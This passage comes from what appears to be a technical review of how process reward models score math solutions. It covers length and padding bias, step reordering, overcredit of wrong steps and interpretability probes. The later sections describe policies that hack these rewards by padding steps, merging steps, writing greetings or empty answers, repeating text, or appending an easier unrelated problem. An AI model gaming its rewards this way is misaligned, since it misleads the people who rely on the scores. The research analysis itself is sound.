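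The 47.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM depends partly on the solutions' original scores, so it isn't a direct measure of the model's bias towards recaps. A score above 0.91 can't rise by more than 10%, because the maximum is 1, so the highest-scoring solutions can never count towards the figure. A low score needs only a small increase to pass 10%. Two repetitions raised the baker solution's mean from 0.51 to 0.66, a gain of 29%. A PRM that detects errors well will give faulty solutions low averages, which accurate recaps then raise by adding high-scoring steps.

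Half the solutions in the experiment contained an inserted error, so dilution alone could produce a figure close to the one for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Testing this would require separate figures for correct and corrupted solutions, but Shihab and colleagues report only a combined figure. They also give the average change in score only for Math-Shepherd, so Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's average gain is unknown. If the figure does come mostly from faulty solutions, padding is still a problem for anyone who uses the mean, because it would raise the scores of solutions that the PRM should reject.

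This account also fits the larger effect on shorter solutions, where added lines carry more weight in the mean. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the correlation fell by 0.108 on GSM8K, which has the shorter solutions, and by 0.089 overall.

Shihab and colleagues also inserted neutral filler as a control. For Math-Shepherd, the only PRM with a reported result, the correlation fell by 0.012, with a margin of error of 0.005. They call this insignificant, although the margin excludes zero. The fall is less than a tenth of the one caused by recaps. Extra text alone therefore can't explain the damage, and Math-Shepherd must be responding to something about the recaps, such as their resemblance to reasoning. But the control is a poor test of whether filler inflates scores, because the correlation wouldn't change if filler raised every score by the same amount.

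Three graduate researchers checked 500 edited solutions, covering all types of edit, without knowing which edit each contained or how the PRMs had scored it. They found that 96.4% of the solutions with recaps kept valid reasoning and 99.2% kept their answer, so faulty edits are unlikely to explain much of the effect.

The critic's correlation hardly changed, but this doesn't show that a prompted language model is a safer judge than a trained PRM, because the critic had a different task. It gave each solution a single score of 1 or 0, so there were no step scores for the recaps to dilute, and any shift too small to reverse the verdict was hidden. A generative PRM that scored every step and averaged the scores could be affected as much as the trained PRMs. Shihab and colleagues treat the critic as a control, not a recommendation.

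### The same steps in another order

When the overall score is the mean of the step scores, reordering steps isolates the PRM's behavior better than padding does. The mean doesn't depend on order, so the overall score can change only if the PRM gives the same steps different scores.

Shihab and colleagues moved a step only if it still came after everything it relied on. Within that limit, they either reversed the order where possible or moved the highest-scoring movable step to the front or the back. Moving the highest-scoring step requires access to the PRM's scores, while reversing the order requires only the text.

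| Model | Fall in correlation | Scores raised by over 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.152 | 32.8% |
| Skywork | 0.115 | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.049 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.035 | 21.5% |
| RLHFlow | −0.014 | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.014 | Not reported |

Order affected Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's scores more than recaps did, while the opposite was true for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-Math-PRM. Math-Shepherd's average score rose by 0.021. Its scores for correct solutions stayed about the same, but those for corrupted solutions rose, making the two groups harder to tell apart.

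Some of the score changes after reordering may be justified. The human checkers rejected 11.3% of the reordered solutions, mostly because the new order broke a dependency between steps, compared with 3.6% of the solutions with recaps. Shihab and colleagues removed the rejected solutions, but the checkers saw only a sample. If the unchecked reordered solutions were faulty at the same rate, about one in nine no longer made sense, and a PRM should score those lower. This could account for part of the fall in correlation, but it can't explain why almost a third of Math-Shepherd's scores rose.

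PRM-BiasBench tests order on a smaller scale, by moving clauses within a step. For example, a step might give the number of apples before the reason for it. This had little effect on average, but for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM it produced the widest spread of any harmless edit, with a standard deviation of 0.08 compared with 0.02 for added words. A PRM can therefore be more sensitive to the order of a short explanation than to its length. The experiment doesn't show how the two models it tested would score solutions with whole steps reordered.

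In their last edit, Shihab and colleagues opened each step with a stock phrase that expresses certainty, which adds a few words but no reasoning. This edit had the weakest effect on most of the models. The correlation fell by 0.020 at most, and the share of scores that rose by over 10% ranged from 2.8% for RLHFlow to 13.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Because the phrases change both the steps' tone and length, these results can't be attributed to length alone.

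### Why the experiments disagree

The three sets of results seem to conflict. Longer text gets higher scores in *CoLD*, makes almost no difference in PRM-BiasBench, and has very different effects on different PRMs in *EST-PRM*. The table shows how else the length tests differ.

| | *CoLD* (main plot) | PRM-BiasBench | *EST-PRM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What increases | Words per step | Words per step | Number of steps |
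| PRM | Not named | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork | Five, including both of these |
| Score compared | Each step's own | Lowest step (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM) or last step (Skywork) | Mean of all steps |
| Result | Higher scores, size not given | Average changes of −0.01 and −0.03 | Over 10% higher for 1.9% to 47.6% of solutions |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's results in PRM-BiasBench and *EST-PRM* can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. The papers' descriptions make clear that PRM-BiasBench lengthened existing steps, while *EST-PRM* added new ones. A PRM can ignore extra words within a step and still give a high score to a separate line that restates a result. But this distinction doesn't reconcile *CoLD* with PRM-BiasBench, because both lengthened steps without changing their number.

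The aggregation rule could produce the same contrast for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM even if the model had no bias toward recaps. The two recaps raise the baker solution's mean by 29% but leave its minimum at 0.04, so a researcher who used the minimum would report no effect from the same PRM and the same text. *EST-PRM* reports only means, so we can't tell whether this happened there. Shihab and colleagues could check without a new experiment by applying the minimum and the product to the step scores they already have.

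The rule is less likely to explain the conflicting results on longer wording. If a PRM raised the score of every lengthened step, the minimum and the last score would rise as well. They might not rise if GPT-4o lengthened only some of the steps in each solution, since the lowest-scoring or last step might be one it left unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues' examples each show a single edited step, and their description doesn't make clear whether the others changed too. In *CoLD*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote every step.

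Scores close to the maximum are a more serious concern, and the PRM-BiasBench results table allows a partial check. Changing the numbers in the question lowered Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by 0.85 on average. Since scores can't fall below 0, the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the other edits started from the same solutions, added words could have raised the average by at most 0.15. ProcessBench also contains many faulty solutions, which a good PRM should score low, so such a high average suggests that the pairs came mainly from solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM accepted. The pairs may therefore have included few steps with intermediate scores, where the same shift in the logits would have changed the score most.

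This could hide a moderate length bias in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. But even a small gain should have made the average score higher with more words than with fewer, and the two averages are equal to two decimal places. For Skywork, the same calculation shows only that the original average was at least 0.45. Its scores may have had plenty of room to rise, but they fell slightly. A test on steps that score between 0.2 and 0.8 would show whether either PRM has a length bias.

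The printed examples don't support edit size as the explanation for the two papers' different results. In PRM-BiasBench's example of added words, an incorrect step about dividing both sides of an equation grows from 15 words and symbols to 37, about two and a half times its original length, and remains incorrect. *CoLD*'s rewritten steps grow to less than twice their original length, and its duplicated steps to exactly twice. If these examples are typical, the experiment with the larger additions found the smaller effect. But neither paper reports the average increase in length, so edit size could still explain the difference. It would be easy to test this by lengthening the same step by 50%, 100% and 200% and comparing the scores.

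The remaining possible explanation is the choice of model. It can't explain why PRM-BiasBench and *EST-PRM* got different results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, because both used the same 7-billion-parameter version. It could well explain the disagreement between PRM-BiasBench and *CoLD*'s main plot. The unnamed PRM in that plot may be the one Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K and used as the baseline in most of their experiments. Different training labels could have given it a preference for long steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork lack.

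In *CoLD*'s selection experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM selected long solutions on MATH500 under the same minimum rule that Tiwari and colleagues used, which is a reason for caution about this explanation. Best-of-N selection can also depend on score differences too small to appear in an average rounded to two decimal places. If an original solution scores 0.981 and its longer version scores 0.984, best-of-N selects the longer one. Zheng and colleagues' candidates include both versions, so counting how often Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored the longer one higher would show whether it has this kind of bias.

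## Scoring errors on unedited solutions

Researchers measure how often a process reward model misjudges ordinary, unedited solutions written by language models by comparing its judgments with known step labels. This shows which kinds of step the model gets wrong, but not why, because length, difficulty, step type and position vary together in these solutions. Tests on edited solutions can show whether a change in length changes a score, though they don't measure how often the model misjudges unedited ones.

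### A judge that is harsh on long and late steps

*LUCID* gives the most detailed breakdown by length. It examines GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model that was prompted, not trained, to mark each step as sound or unsound, so a trained PRM may make different errors. GPT-5-mini rated 594,690 steps from PRM800K and called 83.1% of them sound, while the human labellers had called 91.3% sound.

| Length of step | Number of steps | Sound, according to humans | Sound, according to GPT-5-mini | Gap in points |
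|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% | −10.1 |
| 50–100 | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| 100–200 | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% | −7.6 |
| 200–500 | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% | −29.9 |

The human labels barely change with length in these groups, so the long steps were rated too low. Another 188 steps were longer than 500 characters and had the same gap of about 30 points. But only 3% of all steps exceed 200 characters, which is probably why the correlation between length and rating error was just −0.03 on a test set of 1,000 steps, compared with −0.25 for position.

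GPT-5-mini also sorted the steps into six types. The next table shows the gap in percentage points for each type at three places in the solution. A minus sign means GPT-5-mini was too harsh.

| Type of step | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | +2.6 | −2.2 | −12.0 |
| Strategy | +3.5 | −1.0 | −14.7 |
| Inference | −7.3 | −12.9 | −27.9 |
| Verification | +13.7 | −15.1 | −30.2 |
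| Computation | −2.5 | −13.8 | −34.4 |
| Restatement | +9.7 | −3.3 | −43.9 |
| All steps | +2.7 | −10.4 | −32.2 |

On the test set, GPT-5-mini underrated computation steps by 14.6 points, more than any other type. These steps tend to be the longest, so the bias here is against long steps.

Length can't explain the largest gap in the table. The paper's example of a restatement, "Thus the answer is 42", is very short, yet GPT-5-mini's scores were harshest for restatements near the end. Its scores for early restatements were too high, but this may partly reflect the labels. *LUCID* counts PRM800K's neutral steps, which include correct repetitions, as unsound, so a judge that scored only correctness would appear to score them too high.

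Length, or the complexity that comes with it, probably makes GPT-5-mini harsher too, since position and type don't seem to explain the whole 30-point gap on long steps. The gap for computations is 34.4 points in the last fifth and 21.0 in the fourth. Even if every long step were a computation, about two thirds of them would have to fall in the last fifth and the rest in the fourth to produce a 30-point gap. That seems unlikely, since the last fifth holds only 8% of all steps.

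*LUCID* also reports a regression that includes type, position and length together, which could in principle separate their effects. But it gives position almost no effect on GPT-5-mini's ratings (a coefficient of 0.04), which is hard to reconcile with the fall in steps rated sound from 92% in the first fifth to 60% in the last. The regression also can't account for difficulty, because the dataset had lost its difficulty levels and every problem received the same default. Difficulty does seem to matter, since GPT-5-mini's accuracy on ProcessBench was 94.6% for steps from GSM8K but 72.3% for steps from the much harder Omni-MATH.

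The results by type also depend on how GPT-5-mini sorted the steps. A second model, GLM-5.2, re-sorted 200 of them and agreed on 91% of the computations, but on only 27% of the restatements and 12% of the verifications. The finding on computations holds under GLM-5.2's sorting, with a gap of 15 to 20 points, but the finding on restatements is less certain. When GLM-5.2 was the judge, it was much less harsh, with a gap of 1.4 points overall and 2.0 on computations, so other judges may not share GPT-5-mini's pattern.

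These errors matter when step ratings are used to select solutions. Choosing a solution to each of 7,348 problems by GPT-5-mini's average step rating gave a correct one 15.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% using the human labels.

A judge that rejects many sound steps can still miss most errors. Of the 1,000 steps in the test set, 84 were unsound. GPT-5-mini rejected only 18 of these, along with 144 sound steps.

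### Wrong steps with high scores

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained PRMs also accept many wrong steps as correct. The paper calls this "overcredit bias" and measures it by the false-positive rate, the share of wrong steps that a model accepts. The table gives the paper's figures for PRMBench.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
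|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o (prompt only) | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that existing models consistently accept too much, but GenPRM is an exception. It rejects nearly half of the correct steps.

PRMBench's developers created its errors by having a language model alter correct solutions, so the benchmark isn't a sample of ordinary output. The results are similar on ProcessBench, whose solutions contain errors that models made themselves. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM passed 96.4% of the flawless GSM8K solutions but found the first error in only 71.0% of the faulty ones. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 83.4% and 54.8%. These figures assume that the column headings in the paper's table are swapped, as they seem to be, because that reading fits the benchmark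 and the paper's argument. The PRM may have missed some of the first errors because it wrongly flagged an earlier step.

One PRMBench category tests whether a PRM marks down redundant steps, which is directly relevant to step inflation. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 49.1 in this category, its lowest score in any category and well below its overall 65.5. This PRM is therefore unlikely to penalise padding reliably, though that isn't necessarily a fault.

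Agrawal and colleagues trace the false positives partly to the training labels. A solution counts as wrong if it contains a single wrong step, and there are often many correct steps before that one. The baker solution has two correct steps before its first error, and a solution that goes wrong at step 10 has nine. In PRM800K, by their count, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. The two figures fit together. If each step had an independent 73.1% chance of being correct, about 15% of six-step solutions would be flawless. (*LUCID* reports a higher share of correct steps in the same dataset because it filtered the steps first.)

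Such labels affect the PRM through the cross-entropy loss. When there is no evidence of whether a step is correct, the score that minimises the loss is the share of correct steps in the training data, here 0.73. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the step passes. The score falls below 0.5 only when there is evidence that is at least 2.7 times as likely to appear in a wrong step as in a correct one.

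A PRM that behaves this way may still be well calibrated, and a higher threshold would remove some of the false positives. Best-of-N selection uses no threshold, and adding the same amount to every step score wouldn't change how solutions rank by their minimum or mean score. Selection suffers when a particular wrong step scores higher than correct ones.

There are also reasons to doubt that the label imbalance explains most of the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was trained on labels from Monte Carlo estimates and a judge model, so the balance of labels in PRM800K is weak evidence about the balance in its training data. Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned this PRM on matched pairs of correct and wrong steps, which balances the labels. With the usual loss, its false-positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. The fine-tuning may have been too brief to undo the original training, but the result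 gives little support to the idea that imbalance is the main cause.

The imbalance could produce a length bias. The longer a solution runs before its first error, the more positive labels it contributes, so a PRM might learn to give long solutions higher scores. But the paper doesn't break down the false positives by length or position, so it offers no evidence for or against this.

It does calculate how false positives limit best-of-N selection. Suppose a reward model simply accepts or rejects whole solutions, and the final choice is a random one among those accepted. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $\alpha$ the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the share of correct solutions that the model rejects. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of choosing a correct one approaches

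$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 0$ and half the candidates correct, the limit is 71%, however many solutions the policy writes. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct solutions is less serious because it only slows the search. Their formula supports this only when there are no false positives. If $\beta$ rises to 0.3 in the example, the limit drops to 64%. A PRM with numerical scores can exceed this limit if it ranks the correct solutions above the wrong ones it accepts.

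### Checking a solution against itself

Wrong steps may also pass because PRMs mainly check whether a solution's steps are consistent with each other. Suppose the baker solution began with "6 trays of 9 rolls make 54 rolls" and had no other mistakes. Each later step would follow from the one before, and the error would show only when the first step was compared with the question, which says that a tray holds 8 rolls.

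Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They had reward models choose among ordinary solutions but hid or swapped part of the models' input. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers for two PRMs, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. Skywork chose among 16 solutions from a strong 7-billion-parameter policy, and RLHFlow chose among 8 from a weak 1-billion-parameter policy.

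| What the PRM read | Skywork (1.5B) | RLHFlow (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.1 | 31.1 |
| No first half of the solution | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| No second half of the solution | 64.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question | 65.4 | 23.2 |
| No selection by a PRM | 64.4 | 24.8 |

Skywork could add little accuracy because its policy was already good. RLHFlow's results are clearer. It raised the policy's accuracy by 8.2 points with the correct question and 6.3 points with no question, but with the wrong question it did worse than no selection. A PRM is therefore sensitive to conflicts between the question and the solution, even though it can still be useful without the question. Tiwari and colleagues' edits to the question had similar effects on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

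Xu and colleagues infer that PRMs don't really understand the problem. Their data don't establish this, because a solution usually repeats the important numbers, and a reader can often reconstruct the question from them. The experiment also doesn't test for length bias, because every candidate lost half of its steps, so a preference for longer solutions would have affected the full and halved versions in much the same way.

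### Solutions by reasoning models

The most widely used PRMs were developed when mathematical solutions were short and tidy. Reasoning models write much longer ones, full of doubts, repeated checks and changes of plan. Asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, one standard model pairs the terms and reaches −50 in a few lines. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B reaches −50 the same way, then expresses doubt about the answer and tests the method on the first 2, 4, 6 and 10 terms.

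*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested whether a PRM can guide such models. At each step, the policy generated five candidates, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored them, and the policy continued from the highest-scoring one. The table compares the accuracy (%) of a single unguided attempt with that of the guided search.

| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
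|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard mathematical models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
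| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

The PRM helped the standard models in all 12 cases and made the reasoning models worse in 8 of 9. Most of the losses are small, some too small to mean much, but a search with five candidates per step should produce a gain. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, gained 17.5 points, which may be an error in the table. Its guided result is higher than the 32% of problems it solved in at least one of four attempts, and no other guided result in the table exceeds the corresponding four-attempt score.

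DeepSeekMath was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't write long deliberations, and it benefited from the PRM. Dontsov and colleagues take this as a sign that the deliberation is the problem, and suspect that its unfamiliar style causes the PRM to make scoring errors.

To investigate, they tested how well the PRM's scores could be predicted from its internal layers. The PRM processes text in 28 successive layers, each of which represents a step as a long list of numbers. The researchers took 12,000 steps from each policy and recorded the PRM's score for each step and the numbers from every layer. For each layer, they fitted a linear probe, which is a linear formula that predicts the score from those numbers, and tested it on steps they had held back. They measured the probe's accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always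 guessing the average score.

For the standard models, $R^2$ was near zero in the early layers and rose mainly in the second half of the network. For the reasoning models, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Early layers usually represent simple properties of a text, so simple properties predict much of how the PRM scores these steps. The probe doesn't show which properties these are, but step length could be one of them. It also doesn't prove that the PRM relies on them, because a simple property can be correlated with whatever the PRM uses.

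The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a layer's numbers into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. They selected the 50 features at layer 15 that were most consistently more active on reasoning models' text than on standard models' text. Ten of these responded to mathematical content, such as equations or the word "remainder". The other 40 responded to spacing, punctuation, special characters and other formatting.

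Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM detects style and does not evaluate the mathematics, but their evidence does not show that style changes the score. They chose the 40 features because they distinguish the two kinds of text, which differ in presentation, so the features show only that the PRM encodes this difference. Testing whether it affects the score would require switching the features off, or reformatting the text, and scoring the same steps again.

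The study also doesn't test whether longer reasoning causes the errors. The researchers averaged each feature's activity per token, which keeps long texts from inflating the comparison of features, but they didn't compare short and long solutions by the same policy. Length, formatting and self-checking increase together in reasoning models' solutions, and any of them could cause the errors. Corrections of earlier mistakes could also cause them if the PRM has learned to reject everything that follows an error. Removing the repeated checks from some solutions and only the unusual formatting from others would help separate these explanations.

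## What happens when a search or a training run maximises the score

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons: fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a retraining pipeline. DeepSeek trained the first version of the model on rules that checked only the answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports hacking of another reward model, which scored helpfulness.

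Repetition was already a known form of the problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao et al., 2024) capped the rewards for individual steps so that a policy couldn't raise its total by repeating itself. If no step can earn more than zero, another copy of a correct line can't increase the total.

### Why training magnifies a small bias

Best-of-N selection applies a length bias once per problem, while training applies it at every update. Each new batch of training solutions comes from a policy that earlier updates have already shifted in the direction of the bias.

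Some training algorithms also enlarge small differences in reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions, four right with a reward of 1 and four wrong with a reward of 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are +1 for the right solutions and −1 for the wrong ones. On a harder problem, all eight solutions are wrong, and the PRM gives 0.50 to the four short ones and 0.51 to the four long ones. The average is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the adjusted rewards are +1 for the long solutions and −1 for the short ones. A bias of 0.01 therefore pushes the policy towards longer solutions as strongly as correctness pushed it towards right ones on the easier problem.

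Real scores vary for many other reasons, which weakens this effect. But those reasons differ from problem to problem, while a bias always shifts scores in the same direction. The bias has the most influence on problems where the solutions are otherwise alike, including those that are too hard for the policy.

As training changes the policy, its text also becomes less and less like the data the PRM was trained on. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model is trained on only a tiny fraction of them. It has to extrapolate to the rest. A PRM may therefore pass every test on ordinary solutions and still give a high score to something no ordinary policy would write, such as an empty answer.

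### Sums, minimums and three failures

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the hacking on the way reinforcement learning assigns credit to steps. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. In standard reinforcement learning, a step's credit is its own reward plus all the later ones (which may count for less the further away they are). Their method, PURE, replaces this sum with a minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

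$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The table compares the two rules on a version of the baker problem that begins with two lines of planning. The scores are invented and, as with Cheng and colleagues' PRM, can be negative for wrong steps.

| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First we find how many rolls are left." | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
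| "Then we find the number of bags and the income." | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| "48 − 3 = 45 rolls." | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| "45 ÷ 5 = 8 bags." | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| "8 × 2 = 16 dollars." | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Training on the sum of the step scores makes the planning more likely and the calculations less likely, including the correct one. Training on the minimum discourages every step up to the error, much as a verifiable reward discourages a solution with a wrong answer.

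To put this into practice, Cheng and colleagues keep the usual training code and change only the step rewards. They multiply each reward by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

With their setting of $T = 0.1$, the wrong division in the table gets a weight of 0.88, the last line 0.12 and the other lines almost nothing. The new rewards add up to −0.58, close to the true minimum of −0.6.

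The sum can also grow with the number of steps, while the minimum always stays within the range of a single score.

In training, runs that used the sum collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 their average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. Typically, the policy thought about a problem without solving it. In one response to a trigonometry problem, it sets out seven headed steps and names the identities to use, but never calculates a value. This supports the account in the table, in which planning lines score well and lead the policy to plan more. It is weaker evidence about the number of steps, since a policy can replace calculations with plans without writing more lines.

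Another failure came from the baseline, the amount an algorithm subtracts from a reward to tell whether it is better than usual. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting, at each step, the average reward per step of the other solutions to the same problem. Suppose that average is 0.15 and a solution earns a total of 0.6. After the subtraction, the solution scores 0.45 if it has 1 step, 0 if it has 4, and −0.9 if it has 10. The policy learned to avoid the blank lines that marked the end of a step, so that its whole solution counted as one step. In the paper's example, it works through a geometry problem this way and gets √545 instead of the correct answer, 30. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps, and dividing by the maximum length instead of the actual one, removed the incentive.

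The last failure also occurred under the minimum rule, in every run that used only the PRM. PURE trained the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model stably for about 270 updates. Then the PRM's rewards rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, because the policy had started to write a word of thanks, a birthday greeting or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, without information about whether more will follow. A polite opening line contains no error, so it can score well even if no solution comes after it. The minimum rule may add to the problem by favouring a single harmless line, since each further step could lower the score.

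To remedy this, they gave verifiable rewards on about 800 of the 8,000 problems and kept the PRM's rewards on all of them. The table shows the average accuracy (%) on the five tests.

| Policy | Before training | Verifiable rewards only | PRM only | PRM and 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

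The mixed reward did best with all three policies. Its largest lead over the verifiable reward, 5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is also the least reliable, because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the mixed run scored 82.5% and the verifiable run 60.0%. Without AMC23, that lead shrinks to 0.6 points, while the lead on the other two policies is still about 3.5 points. (The paper prints an average of 49.3 for the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the run's five scores average 48.3.)

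The PRM-only column overstates performance for a different reason. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint saved during training, which came before reward hacking began. A developer without correct answers to check against would not know when to stop training.

Verifiable rewards didn't always prevent a collapse either. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards in a mixed run, accuracy fell suddenly around update 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended with the right answer. These earned the verifiable reward, and the PRM had never learned to penalise repetition. The collapse came five updates after the first such solutions appeared. Withholding the reward from solutions with repeated text hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

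### Splitting steps and merging them

Rahman and colleagues found that one PRM could teach a policy to write many more steps or only one, depending on how they turned its verdicts into a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems with the generative PRM described earlier, the version that explains each verdict. One of their formulas was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps that the PRM marks correct, $n$ is the number of steps, and $y$ is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. A solution in the wrong format gets nothing.

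The baker solution has two correct and two wrong steps, so if the PRM's judgements are all accurate, $k/n$ is 0.5, $y$ is 0 and the reward is 0.20. Adding eight trivial but correct lines raises $k/n$ to 10/12 and the reward to 0.33. The padded failure still can't score higher than a solution that the PRM accepts, since $k/n$ contributes at most 0.4. But when the PRM rejects every solution in a group, their rewards differ only through $k/n$, and GRPO rescales those differences to unit standard deviation.

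The policy did learn step inflation. The average number of steps and the reward rose together throughout training, and this formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried. They print two of the policy's solutions to one problem about number bases, a 19-line solution from after 80 updates and a 39-line solution from after 270. The longer one uses separate lines for remarks such as that 97 in base *b* is "another number in base b". Both solutions reach the right answer. If the PRM accepted every line, both earned the full reward of 1, so the extra lines didn't increase the reward on this problem. The policy seems to have learned a general habit of adding steps that raised its reward on other problems.

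A second formula filters the PRM's outputs instead of averaging them. It reinforces only the correct steps of accepted solutions and discourages only the wrong steps of rejected ones. It reached the highest accuracy of the formulas compared, 44.0% on three tests. Without a penalty for extra steps, however, the step count grew even more sharply. The PRM flagged few errors in very long solutions, so the filter removed little.

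The opposite failure appeared with a method from earlier work, which gives each correct step $+1/n$ and each wrong step $-1/n$. The policy put whole solutions inside a single pair of step markers. The cause is the baseline, which subtracts the group's average step reward from every step. Suppose a group contains one flawless solution with 1 step and another with 10. The average reward over all 11 steps is 2/11, or 0.18. After the subtraction, the short solution has 1 − 0.18, or 0.82, and the long one has 10 × (0.1 − 0.18), or about −0.82. Rahman and colleagues explain that a policy prefers one step worth 1 to several diluted ones, but dilution alone can't be the reason, because ten correct steps worth 0.1 each also add up to 1. Cheng and colleagues' per-step baseline had the same flaw and the same result.

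The most drastic failure didn't depend on length. When the reward was only the PRM's final verdict, with no format check, the policy attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one it could solve. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave the maximum score. Within 50 to 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Rahman and colleagues then required exactly one answer and nothing after it. With this constraint, training on the PRM's final verdict beat training on the true answers, averaging 47.4% against 43.9% on six mathematics tests. Some of the tests have only 30 or 40 problems, but the lead holds when accuracy is averaged over 16 attempts at each problem (45.2% against 41.4%).

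The reward in the run that beat true answers contains no $k/n$, so the win isn't evidence for step scores. The PRM writes out its check of each step and then gives one verdict, so it works as an outcome reward model that reasons step by step, and splitting a step earns nothing directly. On the three tests used to compare formulas, this reward reached 41.1%, while the formula that filters the step verdicts reached 44.0%. The comparison with true answers is also slightly uneven. The PRM has 14 billion parameters and learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model, so the 7-billion-parameter policy was indirectly learning from larger models.

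The ranking of the two PRMs also reversed. The version without explanations had been slightly better on ProcessBench, but as a training reward it reached only 44.1%, more than three points below the version with explanations. A benchmark of finished solutions evidently doesn't measure everything that matters when a policy optimises against the score.

### Repetition when rewards add up

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) saw the simplest kind of padding when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary PRM and with PQM, a PRM that learns to rank the steps of a solution. In both runs, the reward rose quickly while the solutions became very long, a measure of repeated phrases approached its maximum, and accuracy on test problems fell. The paper plots these changes but doesn't give figures for their size.

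Their alternative, conditional reward modelling (CRM), estimates a probability $h_t$ for each step. This is the chance that step $t$ takes the solution to a point from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The step's reward is

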